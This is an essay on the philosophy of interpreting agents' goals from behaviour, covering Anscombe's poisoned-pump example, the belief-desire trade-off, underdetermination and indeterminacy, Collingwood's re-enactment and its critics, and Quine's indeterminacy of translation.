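# Interpreting an agent's goals from behaviour without assuming determinate mental content

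## What it means to read goals from behaviour

People explain what others do by saying what they wanted and what they believed. For example, they might say that a woman crossed the road because she wanted bread and thought the bakery was on the other side. Philosophers call this practice folk psychology, and people also use it to predict behaviour. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* gives the example of Jay, who wants to avoid Sally and has heard that she will be at tonight's party. Anyone who knows this will predict that Jay will stay away.

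More often, an observer reasons backwards from what someone does to the beliefs and desires behind it. This is interpretation, and people usually do it without noticing. It is puzzling how exact the results are. There may always be one right answer about what a person wanted, down to the last detail, or an explanation may be good even though there is no such answer.

### The man at the pump

Most of the later literature uses an example from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), in which a man pumps water into the cistern that supplies a house. Someone has contaminated the source with a slow poison that the victims will notice only when it is too late to cure them. The people in the house lead a party that runs a great state and is exterminating the Jews. The poisoner thinks better men will take power once these leaders are dead, and he has told the man at the pump all of this.

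A man pumping poisoned water into a house is also contracting his muscles, casting a shadow on a rockery and clicking out a rhythm with the pump, but he is not doing all of these things on purpose. Anscombe's test is whether a certain kind of "Why?" applies, the kind that asks for the agent's reason and not for evidence or a mere cause. *Anscombe's Intention*, a teaching essay from God and the Good Life, applies the test to this man. If asked why he is poisoning the household, he can answer that he wants good men in power. But if asked why he is tapping out that rhythm, he will say he didn't realise he was, so the question doesn't apply.

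The answers also put the descriptions in order. He is moving his arm because he is pumping, and the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that he is pumping because he is replenishing the house's water supply. If he has joined the plot, he is replenishing the supply to poison the inhabitants. For Anscombe, this is one action under a series of descriptions. In *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, Speaks (2004) compares the action to one desk that can be described as both "my desk" and "the only brown thing in the room".

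Three men could make the same arm movements at the pump and be doing different things. One has never heard of the poison and is filling the tank. Another has joined the plot. A third knows about the poison but gives a reply that Anscombe considers, that he didn't care about that and was only doing his job. He is, roughly, earning his wage, though Anscombe asked whether a man can settle what he intends just by saying so. In *The Leopard Does Not Change Its Spots*, Ahlskog and D'Oro use the pump example to argue that the same bodily movements can express different reasoning, so describing the movements is not enough to describe the action.

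Besides watching the men's arms, an observer can see how they respond when circumstances change. If all three were offered a glass from the cistern, only the ignorant man would be likely to drink it. If the wages stopped, the conspirator would probably keep pumping. The question is how much tests like these can show about the men's goals.

### Contents and attitudes

The three men differ in what they believe and want. Philosophers call believing, wanting and intending *propositional attitudes*, which are mental states that take a content. The *intentional content* of a state is what the state is about and how the state presents it, for instance "that the well is poisoned". ("Intentional" here means "about something", not "on purpose".) The same content can go with different attitudes. For example, the conspirator believes that the well is poisoned, while a nervous cook merely fears that it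 is.

Beliefs and desires differ in what philosophers call direction of fit. A belief is supposed to match the world, so if the well turns out to be clean, the conspirator's belief is false and he ought to drop it. Desires work the other way round. If the party chiefs survive, his desire for their deaths is unsatisfied rather than false, and he may try to change the world to match it.

The phrase "how it presents it" matters because picking out the object of a desire is not enough to give its content. Replacing one true description of the object with another can turn a true report of what someone wants into a false one. In the Greek story, Oedipus strikes a stranger on the road, not knowing that the man is his father. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this single blow as striking a person intentionally and striking his father unintentionally. Likewise, Oedipus wanted to hit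 the stranger but did not want to hit his father. Reports of belief work the same way. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports*, Lois Lane believes that Superman is strong but does not believe that Clark Kent is.

This makes the interpreter's job harder, because Oedipus strikes the same man under either description. His horror when he learns the truth is good evidence of how he saw his victim. It is much less clear that such evidence exists for every fine difference between contents. Philosophers call a content *determinate* when exactly one attribution of it is correct, whether or not anyone can find out which.

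### Two senses of "goal"

The word "goal" can mean either the content of a desire, which is what the agent wants as the agent thinks of it, or the end state that the agent's behaviour tends towards.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's example of a spider to illustrate a low-level kind of purposeful behaviour. The spider walks across a table, controlling its legs to get from one place to another. Its movements have an aim, even if it never considered where to go and decided to go there. People, by contrast, commonly weigh their options before adopting a goal, and they know what they are doing. But when someone idly works a sweet wrapper loose while attending to something else, their behaviour is closer to the spider's.

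An agent tends towards an end state only if it adjusts its behaviour to bring that state about; reliably causing the state is not enough. The pumper who has never heard of the poison is killing the household as surely as the conspirator is. But if the water were purified, he would pump exactly as before, whereas if the pipe to the cistern were blocked, he would look for the blockage. Since he adjusts his behaviour to keep the cistern filling but not to keep the poison flowing, the deaths are a side effect and not a goal in either sense.

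A desire can also exist without the matching tendency. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone wants to lose weight but wants ice cream more. The desire to lose weight has a content, and the person may well act on it another day, but nothing they do in front of the freezer tends towards losing weight.

### Why belief and desire come as a pair

Suppose Jay stays at home. The obvious reading is that he wants to avoid Sally and believes she will be at the party, but he would also stay at home if he badly wanted to see her and believed she wasn't going. What people do depends on both what they want and what they think will get it, so an interpreter who is wrong about the desire can still account for the act by being wrong about the belief too.

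Strengths of belief and desire trade off in the same way. Let *p* be the probability that the conspirator assigns to the poison's working, *v* the value he places on its success, and *c* the cost to him of an afternoon at the pump. Suppose that he pumps whenever

*p* × *v* > *c*.

If *c* is 5, a man pumps when *p* × *v* is above 5. A man who is nearly sure of the poison (*p* = 0.9) but only moderately keen on the result (*v* = 10) pumps, because his product is 9. So does a man who thinks the poison is a long shot (*p* = 0.1) but desperately wants the result (*v* = 90), since his product is also 9. An observer who sees either man pumping can conclude that the product is above 5, but learns very little about *p* or *v* separately.

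More observation helps, up to a point. If an observer sends Jay a message that Sally has cancelled, and he then puts on his coat, it seems that he was avoiding her. But this assumes he believed the message. He would also put on his coat if he longed to see Sally and thought the message was a lie meant to keep him away from her. Any sensible observer would reject this far-fetched explanation, but on the basis of assumptions about what it is reasonable for a person to believe rather than anything Jay did.

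Physicists face a similar problem. According to the physicist Pierre Duhem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* presents him, a hypothesis can never be tested alone, because it yields predictions only together with other assumptions. When Newton's mechanics gave the wrong orbit for Uranus, astronomers kept the mechanics, proposed an eighth planet, and found Neptune. An interpreter who predicted that Jay would stay at home and then meets him at the party has the same kind of choice. The interpreter was wrong about the desire, the belief, or some other desire that outweighed the first, and Jay's presence does not show which.

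Asking an agent about its goals is not enough either, because the answer is more behaviour to interpret, and the meaning of the words is another unknown. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, the American philosopher Donald Davidson made a central problem of the fact that people accept a sentence partly because of what it means to them and partly because of what they believe. Speakers of the same language seldom notice this difficulty because they assume that they share most meanings.

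### Underdetermination and indeterminacy

When the evidence fits several interpretations of an agent's goals, one of them may be correct even though nobody can tell which, or there may be no fact about which is correct.

The milder problem is *underdetermination*, in which the evidence is not enough to establish which hypothesis is true, though one may be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a shopper who spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. We can tell that he did not buy six oranges, but not whether he bought one orange and eight apples, two and six, three and four, or four and two. One of these is certainly true, and looking in his bag would show which.

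One question about fictional objects, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is how many hairs there are in Pegasus's tail. If the myths give no number, nothing outside them could make one number right, because there is no horse to examine. This is a case of *indeterminacy*, where no fact makes one of the rival answers correct.

A. W. Moore, in *The Underdetermination/Indeterminacy Distinction and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction*, defines the distinction more exactly. When two contradictory accounts both fit all possible evidence, including evidence nobody will ever collect, the choice between them is merely underdetermined if some fact makes one true and the other false. If no fact does, the choice is indeterminate. Moore warns that this indeterminacy does not mean there are no facts about the subject at all. Someone may think it indeterminate whether a man at a pump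 wants to do his job or to please his employer, and still insist that he is not trying to put out a fire.

On this definition, evidence alone can never show whether one of the rival accounts is true or there is no fact that decides between them, because the accounts fit all the evidence in both cases. Two interpreters might agree about everything Jay has done and would do, find two accounts of his desires that fit, and still disagree about whether one of them is true. One interpreter thinks a further fact, perhaps inside Jay's head, settles what he desires, and the other thinks there is no such fact. To resolve their disagreement, they need an argument about what sort of facts there are.

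### Three questions and the main positions

The debate is about three questions. Does explaining an action require attributing exact mental contents to the agent, or is something less exact enough? Is there always a fact about which contents an agent has? And can behaviour determine which contents those are? An answer to one question need not settle the others. One might think that Jay's desires are perfectly determinate but that no amount of watching would reveal them. Or one might think that explanations in terms of desire are indispensable, even though there is often no fact about exactly which desire the agent had.

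Saying that behaviour fixes an agent's goals could mean that behaviour is only evidence of them, as a footprint is evidence of a boot's size, or that behaviour is all there is to having them. Anscombe wrote that what a man actually does is the first thing to consider in an inquiry into intention, where others would put it last. Speaks objects that if she bases this on how we ordinarily identify other people's intentions, she is confusing how we know about a thing with what the thing depends on. For example, we know about electrons from the blips they cause on a measuring device, but electrons do not depend on those blips.

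The question of whether behaviour can determine goals also applies to learned systems, which get their behaviour from training rather than from rules written by a designer. Such a system need not contain any line of code that states its goal, and two systems that act alike throughout training may act differently in a new situation because they had different goals. The trade-off between belief and desire also arises for these systems, and there are mathematical proofs about how much can be inferred from observed choices.

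R. G. Collingwood and W. H. Dray, whose view Ahlskog and D'Oro defend, thought that understanding an action means rethinking the reasoning that made it the sensible thing to do. Other philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explain an action by the aim it serves and deny that having an aim is just a matter of being causally guided by one's reasons. W. V. O. Quine argued that many incompatible translations fit everything a speaker does, and that no fact makes one of them correct. For Donald Davidson, an interpreter works out a speaker's meanings and beliefs together by treating the speaker as rational, and the rival interpretations that remain are like the Fahrenheit and centigrade scales for one temperature. David Lewis expected the physical facts about a person, together with enough constraints on interpretation, to leave only mild indeterminacy. For Daniel Dennett,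 as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises him, to be a believer is to behave in ways that others can predict by assuming rationality, and two interpretations can be jointly best with nothing further to decide between them.

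## Re-enactment: understanding an action by rethinking its reasons

*Re-enactment* means understanding an action by thinking through for oneself the reasoning that led to it. R. G. Collingwood, an Oxford philosopher and leading archaeologist of Roman Britain, developed the idea in the 1930s to explain how historians can know the past. In the 1950s W. H. Dray used it to argue against the philosopher Carl Hempel, who thought historians explain events the same way physicists do.

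### Hempel's farmers and Dray's reply

Hempel set out his view in "The Function of General Laws in History" (1942). When a bucket of water freezes overnight, we explain it with a particular fact, that the temperature fell below 0°C, and a general law, that water freezes below 0°C. Anyone who knew both would have expected the ice. Hempel thought that historical explanations have the same form, except that historians leave out the law. As Ahlskog and D'Oro retell his example, a historian had written that farmers left the Dust Bowl, the drought-stricken American plains of the 1930s, because living conditions there were getting worse. For Hempel, this explains the migration only because it relies on an unstated law that populations tend to migrate when living conditions deteriorate. He called the historian's version an "explanation sketch", which could be completed by adding the law.

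Beliefs and desires fit this scheme too. A farmer's wish for a better living, and his belief that he would find one further west, take the place of the falling temperature. The law describes what people with such wishes and beliefs tend to do.

Dray answered that the historian's explanation was already complete but was of a different kind. It presents the migration as the conclusion of a practical argument, or an argument about what to do. Roughly, the argument is that it is better to live where conditions will support you, and conditions here no longer do, so the thing to do is leave. Someone who follows this argument can see why leaving made sense without knowing how often other farmers have left in similar circumstances. Saying that an action made sense doesn't imply moral approval, since a burglar's choice of an unlit window makes sense in the same way.

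We can also use practical arguments to predict actions. To predict that Jay will stay away from Sally's party, we need only an idea of what it would be reasonable for him to do, not a law about how people like him behave.

Dray's supporters add that a reason is not a separate cause of an action, in the way that frost is a separate cause of ice. When a woman opens a window, whether she is letting air in or letting a fly out depends on her reason, so we cannot identify the action first and then look for the reason. D'Oro (2009), in *Reclaiming the Ancestors of Simulation Theory*, compares this to arson. Investigators who call a fire arson are redescribing it in terms of someone's motive, not reporting an earlier event, such as the lighting of a match. D'Oro uses this to make sense of Collingwood's puzzling remark that a historian who knows what happened already knows why it happened.

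Hempel had a good answer to Dray, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy*. A principle of reasonable conduct shows at most what a person should have done, whereas the historian wants to know why the person did it. A farmer might have had an excellent reason to escape the drought but left because he had quarrelled with his neighbours. On D'Oro's reading, Collingwood uses "action" for whatever we explain by giving reasons, and leaves anything people do that resists such explanation to natural science. This answers the complaint that people are often irrational, since nobody has to claim that they always act for good reasons. But it doesn't help with the farmer, because getting away from his neighbours is also a reason to leave. Both explanations make his departure reasonable, so we can't tell which is true from the fact that it was reasonable.

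### The inside and the outside of an event

In a passage that Ahlskog and D'Oro quote, Collingwood distinguishes the outside of an event from its inside. The outside is everything about it that we can describe in terms of bodies and their movements, such as Julius Caesar crossing the river Rubicon with certain men on a certain date. The inside is what we can describe only in terms of thought. Roman law did not allow a general to bring his army over that river into Italy, so the inside of this event is Caesar's defiance of the law. Unlike an earthquake, which has only an outside, an action has both, and historians have to study them together.

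*The Idea of History* shows how a historian gets at the inside through Collingwood's example of a historian reading an emperor's edict in the Theodosian Code, a collection of Roman laws. Translating the Latin isn't enough to understand the edict as a historian should. The historian also has to work out what situation the emperor was trying to deal with and how it looked to him. Then they have to treat the situation as their own and ask what could be done about it and what reasons there were for choosing one course over another.

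Boucher (2023), in *'The Idea of History' Revisited*, stresses that for Collingwood the historian criticises a thought while rethinking it, and may conclude that the emperor reasoned badly. Boucher also explains why Collingwood held that physical circumstances alone cannot explain an action. Living on an island may make one people inward-looking and another seafaring, depending on what each thinks of the sea.

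### The very same thought

Collingwood also made the much stranger claim that a historian who rethinks a past thought revives the same act of thinking, rather than merely having a similar thought. On this view, when a historian rethinks Euclid's thought that the angles at the base of an isosceles triangle are equal, the historian revives Euclid's own act of thinking.

One objection is that Euclid and the historian think the same thing but perform two separate acts of thinking, because they are different people thinking at different times. Collingwood replies with a series of cases. Suppose someone thinks "the angles are equal" for five seconds. It would be arbitrary to count five acts of thought, or ten, or twenty, so we should count one act lasting five seconds. Suppose instead that his attention wanders for three seconds and then returns. Collingwood says this is still one act, which the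 thinker has revived after an interval. But if a gap of three seconds doesn't turn one act into two, a gap of two thousand years shouldn't either. Euclid and the historian are still different people, but Collingwood sees no reason why an act that can happen twice in one mind should not happen in two minds.

The argument is weakest where the man's attention wanders, because one could equally say that he had a thought, lost it, and then had another just like it. Collingwood replies that the fifth second of an unbroken thought is also separate in time from the first. That is true, but in an unbroken thought the thinking continues between those two seconds.

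Collingwood also argues that the objection defeats itself. To say that Euclid's act of thinking differs from mine, I have to compare the two, and he thinks I can know Euclid's act only by performing it. On his view, anyone who denies that we can perform another person's act of thought can know no thoughts except their own. But the objector is unlikely to accept that performing an act of thought is the only way to know it.

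Robson (2024), in *Acts of Thought and Re-enactment in Collingwood's Philosophy of History*, takes up the claim that one person can re-enact another's very act of thought, which other commentators have mostly ignored or rejected. He asks how Harold, in his study on Thursday, could have the same act of thought that Carol had in the library on Wednesday. His answer develops Collingwood's remark that an act of thought has the identity of a *continuant*, something that lasts through time. According to Paez Bonifaci (2026), in *Problemas metafísicos de la reactuación*, Robson compares re-enactment to reassembling a table, in that Harold can put Carol's act of thought back together if he has the right evidence.

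The comparison is imperfect, because a reassembled table is the same table by virtue of having the same planks. Carol's thought leaves no such parts behind, and it's hard to say what Harold's act shares with hers apart from the content and steps of the reasoning. Paez Bonifaci also rejects the comparison with physical objects, but defends Collingwood against Eric Levy, who in 2025 called the doctrine a "metaphysical sinkhole". Levy objects that nobody could check whether a supposed re-enactment was the original act, and that the thought would have to leave time and come back. Paez Bonifaci replies that the historian thinks about *Euclid thinking* the theorem, as well as the theorem itself, and can use evidence to determine whether Euclid did think it. This explains how a historian can be right about Euclid, but not why the historian's act and Euclid's are one act rather than two.

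Collingwood's account is less puzzling on how the historian avoids getting lost in someone else's thoughts. He distinguishes a thought's *immediacy*, which is its place among the thinker's other thoughts and feelings at the time, from the reasoning itself, which can recur elsewhere. When Collingwood follows Plato's argument that knowledge is more than sensation, he doesn't know which rival philosophers Plato had in mind, and he has other thoughts of his own by which to judge the argument. Boucher adds Collingwood's later idea of *incapsulation*. A historian rethinking Caesar's plans remains aware of sitting at a desk many centuries later, and so keeps those plans separate from their own.

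A weaker claim than Collingwood's may be enough to explain actions. Dray thought it mattered that the historian's thought had the same rational force as the agent's, and he regretted that Collingwood had likened this to the identity of an object persisting through time. A historian who follows the emperor's own steps from his premises to his conclusion can see why the edict made sense to the emperor, whether or not this counts as literally performing his act. But even this weaker claim assumes that the emperor had certain premises and took certain steps, which a historian can get right or wrong.

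### Stueber: re-enacting states of mind

The philosopher Karsten Stueber holds that an interpreter has to get the agent's own psychological states right. His book *Rediscovering Empathy* (2006) belongs to a debate about how people work out what others are thinking. According to the *theory theory*, we apply a theory of how people generally behave, while according to *simulation theory*, we imagine ourselves in the other person's position and see what we would think and do.

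Stueber draws on both but gives simulation the central place. He distinguishes *basic empathy*, the ability to see directly that someone is angry or is reaching for a cup, from *reenactive empathy*, which is thinking through another person's reasons in one's own mind. He argues from what it is for a thought to be a reason, whereas most of the evidence in this debate comes from experiments, such as those on the age at which children can predict the behaviour of someone with a false belief.

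One of Stueber's arguments is that whether a thought is a reason depends on its context. In his example, as D'Oro retells it, a man is sitting on a beach under a blue sky. The waves are high, and a boy is shouting for help from the water. The man sees and hears all this but doesn't move, because he fails to connect it with any need to act. He has noticed everything he needs to know, but no rule of logic determines which parts of it matter. If another man jumps in, we understand him only if we see why the waves and the cries mattered to him and the colour of the sky did not. Philosophers call the difficulty of picking out what is relevant the *frame problem*. Stueber thinks we can solve it for another person only by imagining ourselves in that person's place and using our own judgement.

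Stueber's other argument concerns the first person. Levin's review of *Rediscovering Empathy* describes Stueber's example of the belief that President Clinton had an affair. This belief can be my reason for criticising Clinton only if I recognise it as mine, because Linda's believing it gives me no reason to do anything. Stueber concludes that to see how the belief could be *Linda's* reason, I have to entertain it in imagination as if it were my own.

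Like Hempel and unlike D'Oro, Stueber also accepts that reasons cause people's actions. So his version is realist about mental states. The man who jumped in had a state of mind that moved him before anyone tried to interpret him, and a re-enactment is right if it matches that state. This doesn't commit Stueber to the view that every such state has exactly one correct description down to the finest detail.

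### D'Oro and Ahlskog: re-enacting what norms make of an act

D'Oro thinks that Stueber treats Collingwood's account as an answer to the question of how we find out what someone was thinking. On her reading, Collingwood was instead asking what "because" means when we say that someone acted because of something. D'Oro (2023) uses this distinction to defend the humanities in *Why Collingwood Matters*. She argues that we cannot learn the significance of Caesar's crossing of the Rubicon with the methods a palaeontologist uses on fossils, but that this is no failing in palaeontology, because palaeontologists and historians ask different questions.

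Ahlskog and D'Oro hold that Caesar's crossing of the Rubicon got its meaning from the laws of the Republic and what counted as breaking them, not from a speech he recited to himself on the way over. They compare it to raising a hand at an academic conference, which is a request to ask a question because of the rules of such meetings, whatever the person is thinking. To understand either act, we need an insider's knowledge of a way of life, which we can learn from public sources.

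This version is realist about what acts mean. Ahlskog and D'Oro say that the crossing had a determinate meaning, and they insist that the context that counts is the agent's own, so later historians are not free to give the act a new meaning from their own point of view. But they deny that the meaning is an extra object, in the mind or anywhere else. (Paul Roth and other critics accuse Peter Winch, who held a similar view, of believing in just such objects.)

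Public norms can settle what someone did more firmly than why they did it. Roman law made Caesar's crossing of the Rubicon an act of defiance, whether he crossed to save his career or to become master of Rome. Someone who raises a hand at a talk is asking to speak, whether they want an answer or want the audience to notice them. To find out which, we would have to look at what else the person said and did, and several practical arguments might still fit the evidence. So even if norms give an act one correct description, the goal behind it may be less determinate.

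### Telepathy and the inner theatre

Saying that historians revive the thoughts of the dead can sound as though they need access to other people's minds. In 1952 the philosopher Patrick Gardiner suggested that Collingwood had credited historians with something like telepathy. Others took Collingwood to believe in what Gilbert Ryle mocked as the "ghost in the machine", a mind whose contents only its owner can see.

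Collingwood's remarks on memory count against this reading, because he doesn't grant people special access even to their own past thoughts. He imagines a man trying to recover what he was thinking twenty years ago. The man can still picture a night-time walk in a garden, down to the smell of the flowers, but such memories are a poor guide to his thoughts on the walk. He will probably replace the original thought with a later one, as politicians do in their memoirs when they mix ideas from later in their careers into the policies they once advocated. To be sure of what he thought, he needs evidence, such as a letter he wrote at the time, and a historian can use the same kind of evidence about somebody else.

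Boucher makes the same point from Collingwood's other writings, where Collingwood requires historians to show that the evidence demands their answer. Commentators now often go further and say that Collingwood meant re-enactment only as an account of what historical understanding consists in, not as a method. Boucher thinks it was both, since Collingwood also wrote that rethinking a thought is the only way to discover it. Ahlskog and D'Oro attribute the whole objection to an ambiguity in "inside", which can mean inside someone's head or inside a community's way of life. They think W. V. O. Quine's argument about translation relies on the same ambiguity.

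These replies deal with the charge of telepathy, but they don't explain how to choose between two lines of reasoning that fit the same evidence. When Jay puts on his coat after the message about Sally, an interpreter can re-enact a wish to avoid her as easily as a wish to see her. Going through someone's supposed reasoning shows that it is coherent, but not that the person reasoned that way.

### Could a theory of minds do the same work?

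Hempel accepted that imagining oneself in another's place can suggest an explanation, but denied that it can justify one. Levin takes a similar view of Stueber's account. She accepts that reenactive empathy is useful, and perhaps the normal way of understanding people, but not that it is essential.

Levin responds to the argument from context by supposing that there are rough principles about what people with given values and interests will notice in a given kind of situation. Someone who knew these principles and the swimmer's values could work out what mattered to him on the beach without empathising. She adds that if empathy leads to accurate predictions, people must have enough in common for such principles to exist, even if they are hard to find.

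She answers the argument from the first person by pointing out that people seldom mention their beliefs when they give reasons. Someone who has just criticised Clinton will normally say "because he had an affair", which is about Clinton, not the speaker's state of mind. If recognising a belief as one's own plays so small a part in giving reasons, knowing that Linda has the belief and is reasoning from it may be enough to understand her.

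According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stueber argues that we cannot identify which beliefs were the agent's *reasons* from generalisations about beliefs and behaviour, and that people have persistently failed to solve the frame problem. That failure to write down rules of relevance is now weaker evidence for his view. Language models often pick out what matters in a situation although nobody gave them such rules, so an interpreter without the rules may have options other than empathy. Levin's objection seems right as far as it goes. Stueber has shown that we need *some* way of telling what was relevant to the agent, but not that imagination is the only way.

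The objection does less damage to D'Oro's position, because she never claimed that re-enactment was the only way to find out what people think. Someone might predict from statistics that a chess player is about to castle and still not see why castling is a good move. For D'Oro, understanding the move as an action means seeing why it is a good move, and a theory that only predicts would leave this out. She thinks Stueber made himself vulnerable to the objection by agreeing with his opponents that reasons are causes.

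### Emotion

Collingwood thought that we can re-enact thoughts but not feelings. We will never know how the flowers smelt in the garden of Epicurus, he wrote, or relive the triumph of Archimedes, but we have evidence of what these men thought. D'Oro illustrates this with a tribe that would not cross a mountain range because they believed evil spirits lived there. Given that belief, it was reasonable for them to go through a crocodile-infested swamp instead. The historian has to understand that they were afraid of the spirits, but doesn't have to feel their fear.

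The tribe is an easy case because their fear came with a belief that made sense of the detour. Boisserie-Lacroix and Inchingolo (2021), in *Empathy for a reason?*, argue that Stueber's account does not work for actions people do out of emotion. They discuss an example from the literature in which Jane, who hates Joan, gouges holes in a photograph of her. Jane need not believe that this will hurt Joan or achieve anything else. Without such a belief, it is hard to build a practical argument with gouging the photograph as its conclusion. They think that to understand Jane we have to imagine what her hatred feels like, which they call *experiential empathy*.

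On D'Oro's reading of Collingwood, one can say that if no rational explanation fits, Jane did not perform an action at all. This is hard to accept, because she chose whose picture to damage and kept at it. It is more plausible that she acted intentionally and that practical arguments do not cover everything people do intentionally. Collingwood may have had doubts too, since Paez Bonifaci notes that in some manuscripts Collingwood considered giving emotion a place in history. Lawton (2023), in *All History is the History of Emotion*, reworks re-enactment to respond to recent historical research on emotions.

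Sharing a feeling can also require re-enacting a thought. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, I can share your outrage at someone only if I can re-enact your belief that he was rude to you, which requires some grasp of what you count as rude.

### Agents unlike the interpreter

Collingwood admitted that readers can understand an author's works only if their own experience is enough like the author's for the thoughts to take root in their minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses Winch's example of medieval knights to illustrate the difficulty. If understanding a knight means thinking exactly as he did, it's unclear how someone with very different assumptions about the world could understand him.

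Defenders of empathy reply that an interpreter can understand the knight without becoming him. The interpreter imagines holding the knight's assumptions, sets aside any of their own that he did not share, and learns about his society when imagination is not enough. Understanding then comes in degrees, and interpreters can compare and criticise each other's attempts. An agent who is still alive can also object to them.

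Even this fails in some cases. The encyclopedia gives the example of school shooters, some of whom leave manifestos stating their motives. We can read the motives and still not see how they could have been anyone's *reasons* for such an act. We can then only point out that isolated or depressed people sometimes act this way, which is the kind of generalisation Hempel thought lay behind every explanation.

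Differences between people are a more serious problem for Stueber than for Ahlskog and D'Oro. In Stueber's account, interpreters use their own minds as a guide to other people's, which works less well the less alike the minds are. Ahlskog and D'Oro compare the historian to a reader of a period novel, who sets aside the rules of their own life and learns those of the characters. A historian can learn unfamiliar rules without having a mind like the agents', provided that the agents were following rules and left evidence of them.

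D'Oro also points out that Collingwood ties the idea of action to a kind of explanation, not to human beings. We explain people this way more readily than cats and dogs because we think people come closer to being fully rational. But a practical argument may fit behaviour that no reasoning produced. For example, premises about the advantages of the other side of the table would make the spider's walk across it look reasonable, though few people would suppose the spider had thought of them.

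## Quine: translation without facts about meaning

W. V. O. Quine (1908–2000), a philosopher and logician at Harvard, asked what makes a translation correct. He concluded that two translators could give incompatible translations of the same sentences, that both translations could account for everything the speakers say and do, and that no fact would determine which was right. This matters for goals because we state what other people want in our own words. A historian who rethinks an emperor's reasoning, for example, first has to translate his Latin.

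### Translating from nothing

Quine (1960), in *Word and Object*, imagined a linguist among people whose language no outsider has ever studied. She has no dictionary or interpreter, and the language is unrelated to any she knows. She can observe only what happens around the speakers and how they respond. Quine called her task *radical translation*. He knew that real linguists can nearly always find someone who speaks a little of a neighbouring language, but he removed this help to see how much behaviour alone can establish.

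Quine didn't think the restriction was arbitrary, because children learn their first language in the same way. They hear what people say in circumstances that everyone present can observe, and adults correct their attempts. In *Pursuit of Truth* (1992), he writes that linguists, unlike psychologists, have no choice but to be behaviourists, and he concludes that there is nothing in linguistic meaning beyond what people's behaviour in observable circumstances can reveal.

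Suppose a rabbit runs past and a villager says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "Rabbit", or "Lo, a rabbit", as a tentative translation. Listening for more remarks won't tell her enough. If the language has separate sentences for "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit", a villager who sees a white rabbit will probably say only one of them, and she won't learn that he would have agreed to the other two. So she has to ask "Gavagai?" in many situations and see whether he agrees.

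To do this, she needs to recognise yes and no. Gestures are unreliable, since Quine notes that Turkish ones are nearly the reverse of ours. Suppose the villagers answer her questions with either "Evet" or "Yok". She can repeat their remarks to them as questions. People usually agree with what they have just said, so if she mostly hears "Evet", it probably means yes. If her later work goes badly, she can drop this guess and try taking "Yok" as yes instead.

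She also needs to know what prompts an answer. The villager may say yes all day when asked whether someone is away tracking a giraffe, whatever is in front of him. Quine therefore looks for stimulations that change the answer. A stimulation is, for example, a pattern of light reaching the eyes over a few seconds. It belongs to a sentence's *affirmative stimulus meaning* for a speaker if he would say no to the sentence after some other stimulation and then yes after this one. Swapping yes and no gives the *negative stimulus meaning*, and the two together are the sentence's *stimulus meaning*. Quine defines stimulus meaning in terms of stimulations rather than rabbits because a good fake would also prompt a yes, while a real rabbit in bad light might not.

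"Gavagai" and "Rabbit" have the same stimulus meaning. Like "It's raining", both are *observation sentences*, which are true on some occasions and false on others. Speakers who witness the occasion agree at once on whether such a sentence is true. The linguist can also find the villagers' words for "and" and "not" by comparing when they accept a compound sentence with when they accept its parts.

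Most sentences are harder to translate because, like a villager's remarks about his ancestors, they have little to do with what is in front of the speaker. The linguist divides these sentences into recurring pieces, treats the pieces as words, and guesses at their English equivalents and a grammar. Quine calls such guesses *analytical hypotheses*. Together they yield translations of endlessly many sentences she has never tested. When a translation makes the villagers say something absurd, she can credit them with a strange belief or give them a more complicated grammar. Quine knew of no rule for balancing strange beliefs against complicated grammar.

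His thesis of the *indeterminacy of translation* is that two linguists could do all this without error and still finish with conflicting manuals. Each manual would fit all the villagers' dispositions to speak, including those that nobody ever tests. The thesis applies to English too. Someone could translate English into the villagers' language with one manual and back with the other, and get a perverse translation of English into itself.

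### What "gavagai" refers to

Even when the linguist has translated the sentence "Gavagai", she doesn't know what the *word* "gavagai" refers to. Wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached rabbit parts and a brief stage in a rabbit's life. She might point to an ear and then a foot and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. A yes would suggest that the word refers to whole rabbits, but only if she has correctly translated "the same as". Another linguist could take that phrase to mean "belongs with". The yes would then mean that the two parts belong to one rabbit.

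Changes in interpretation can cancel out. For example, suppose the world contains only Flop the rabbit, Rex the dog and Mog the cat. Flop and Rex are running, and Rex is chasing Flop. We assign each animal a partner, so that Flop's is Rex, Rex's is Mog, and Mog's is Flop. We then reinterpret each name as referring to the partner of its usual bearer, and each predicate as true of the partners of the things it usually applies to.

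| Expression | Usual interpretation | Permuted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Flop" | Flop | Rex |
| "Rex" | Rex | Mog |
| "Mog" | Mog | Flop |
| "runs" | true of Flop and Rex | true of Rex and Mog |
| "chases" | true of Rex and Flop, in that order | true of Mog and Rex, in that order |

On the usual interpretation, "Flop runs" is true because Flop is one of the runners. On the permuted interpretation, it is about Rex, and it is still true because "runs" now applies to Rex and Mog. "Mog runs" stays false because it is now about Flop, to whom "runs" no longer applies. "Rex chases Flop" is now about Mog chasing Rex in the permuted sense of "chases", and stays true, while "Flop chases Rex" is now about Rex chasing Mog in that sense, and stays false.

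The same holds for every other sentence in this language. Write π(*a*) for the partner of *a*. No two animals have the same partner, so

a predicate *F* applies to *a* on the usual interpretation exactly when it applies to π(*a*) on the permuted one.

Simple sentences therefore keep their truth values, including those of the form "*a* is the same thing as *b*". Compounds built with "not", "and" and "or" keep theirs too, because their truth depends only on the truth of their parts. "Something runs" and "Everything runs" also keep theirs, because every animal is some animal's partner.

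The argument doesn't depend on there being only three objects. In one of Quine's examples, "Tabitha" refers to the whole universe minus the cat Tabitha, and he reinterprets all other talk of bodies to match. People still agree to "There's a rabbit" in the same situations as before, so we can't rule out the new interpretation by watching when they agree.

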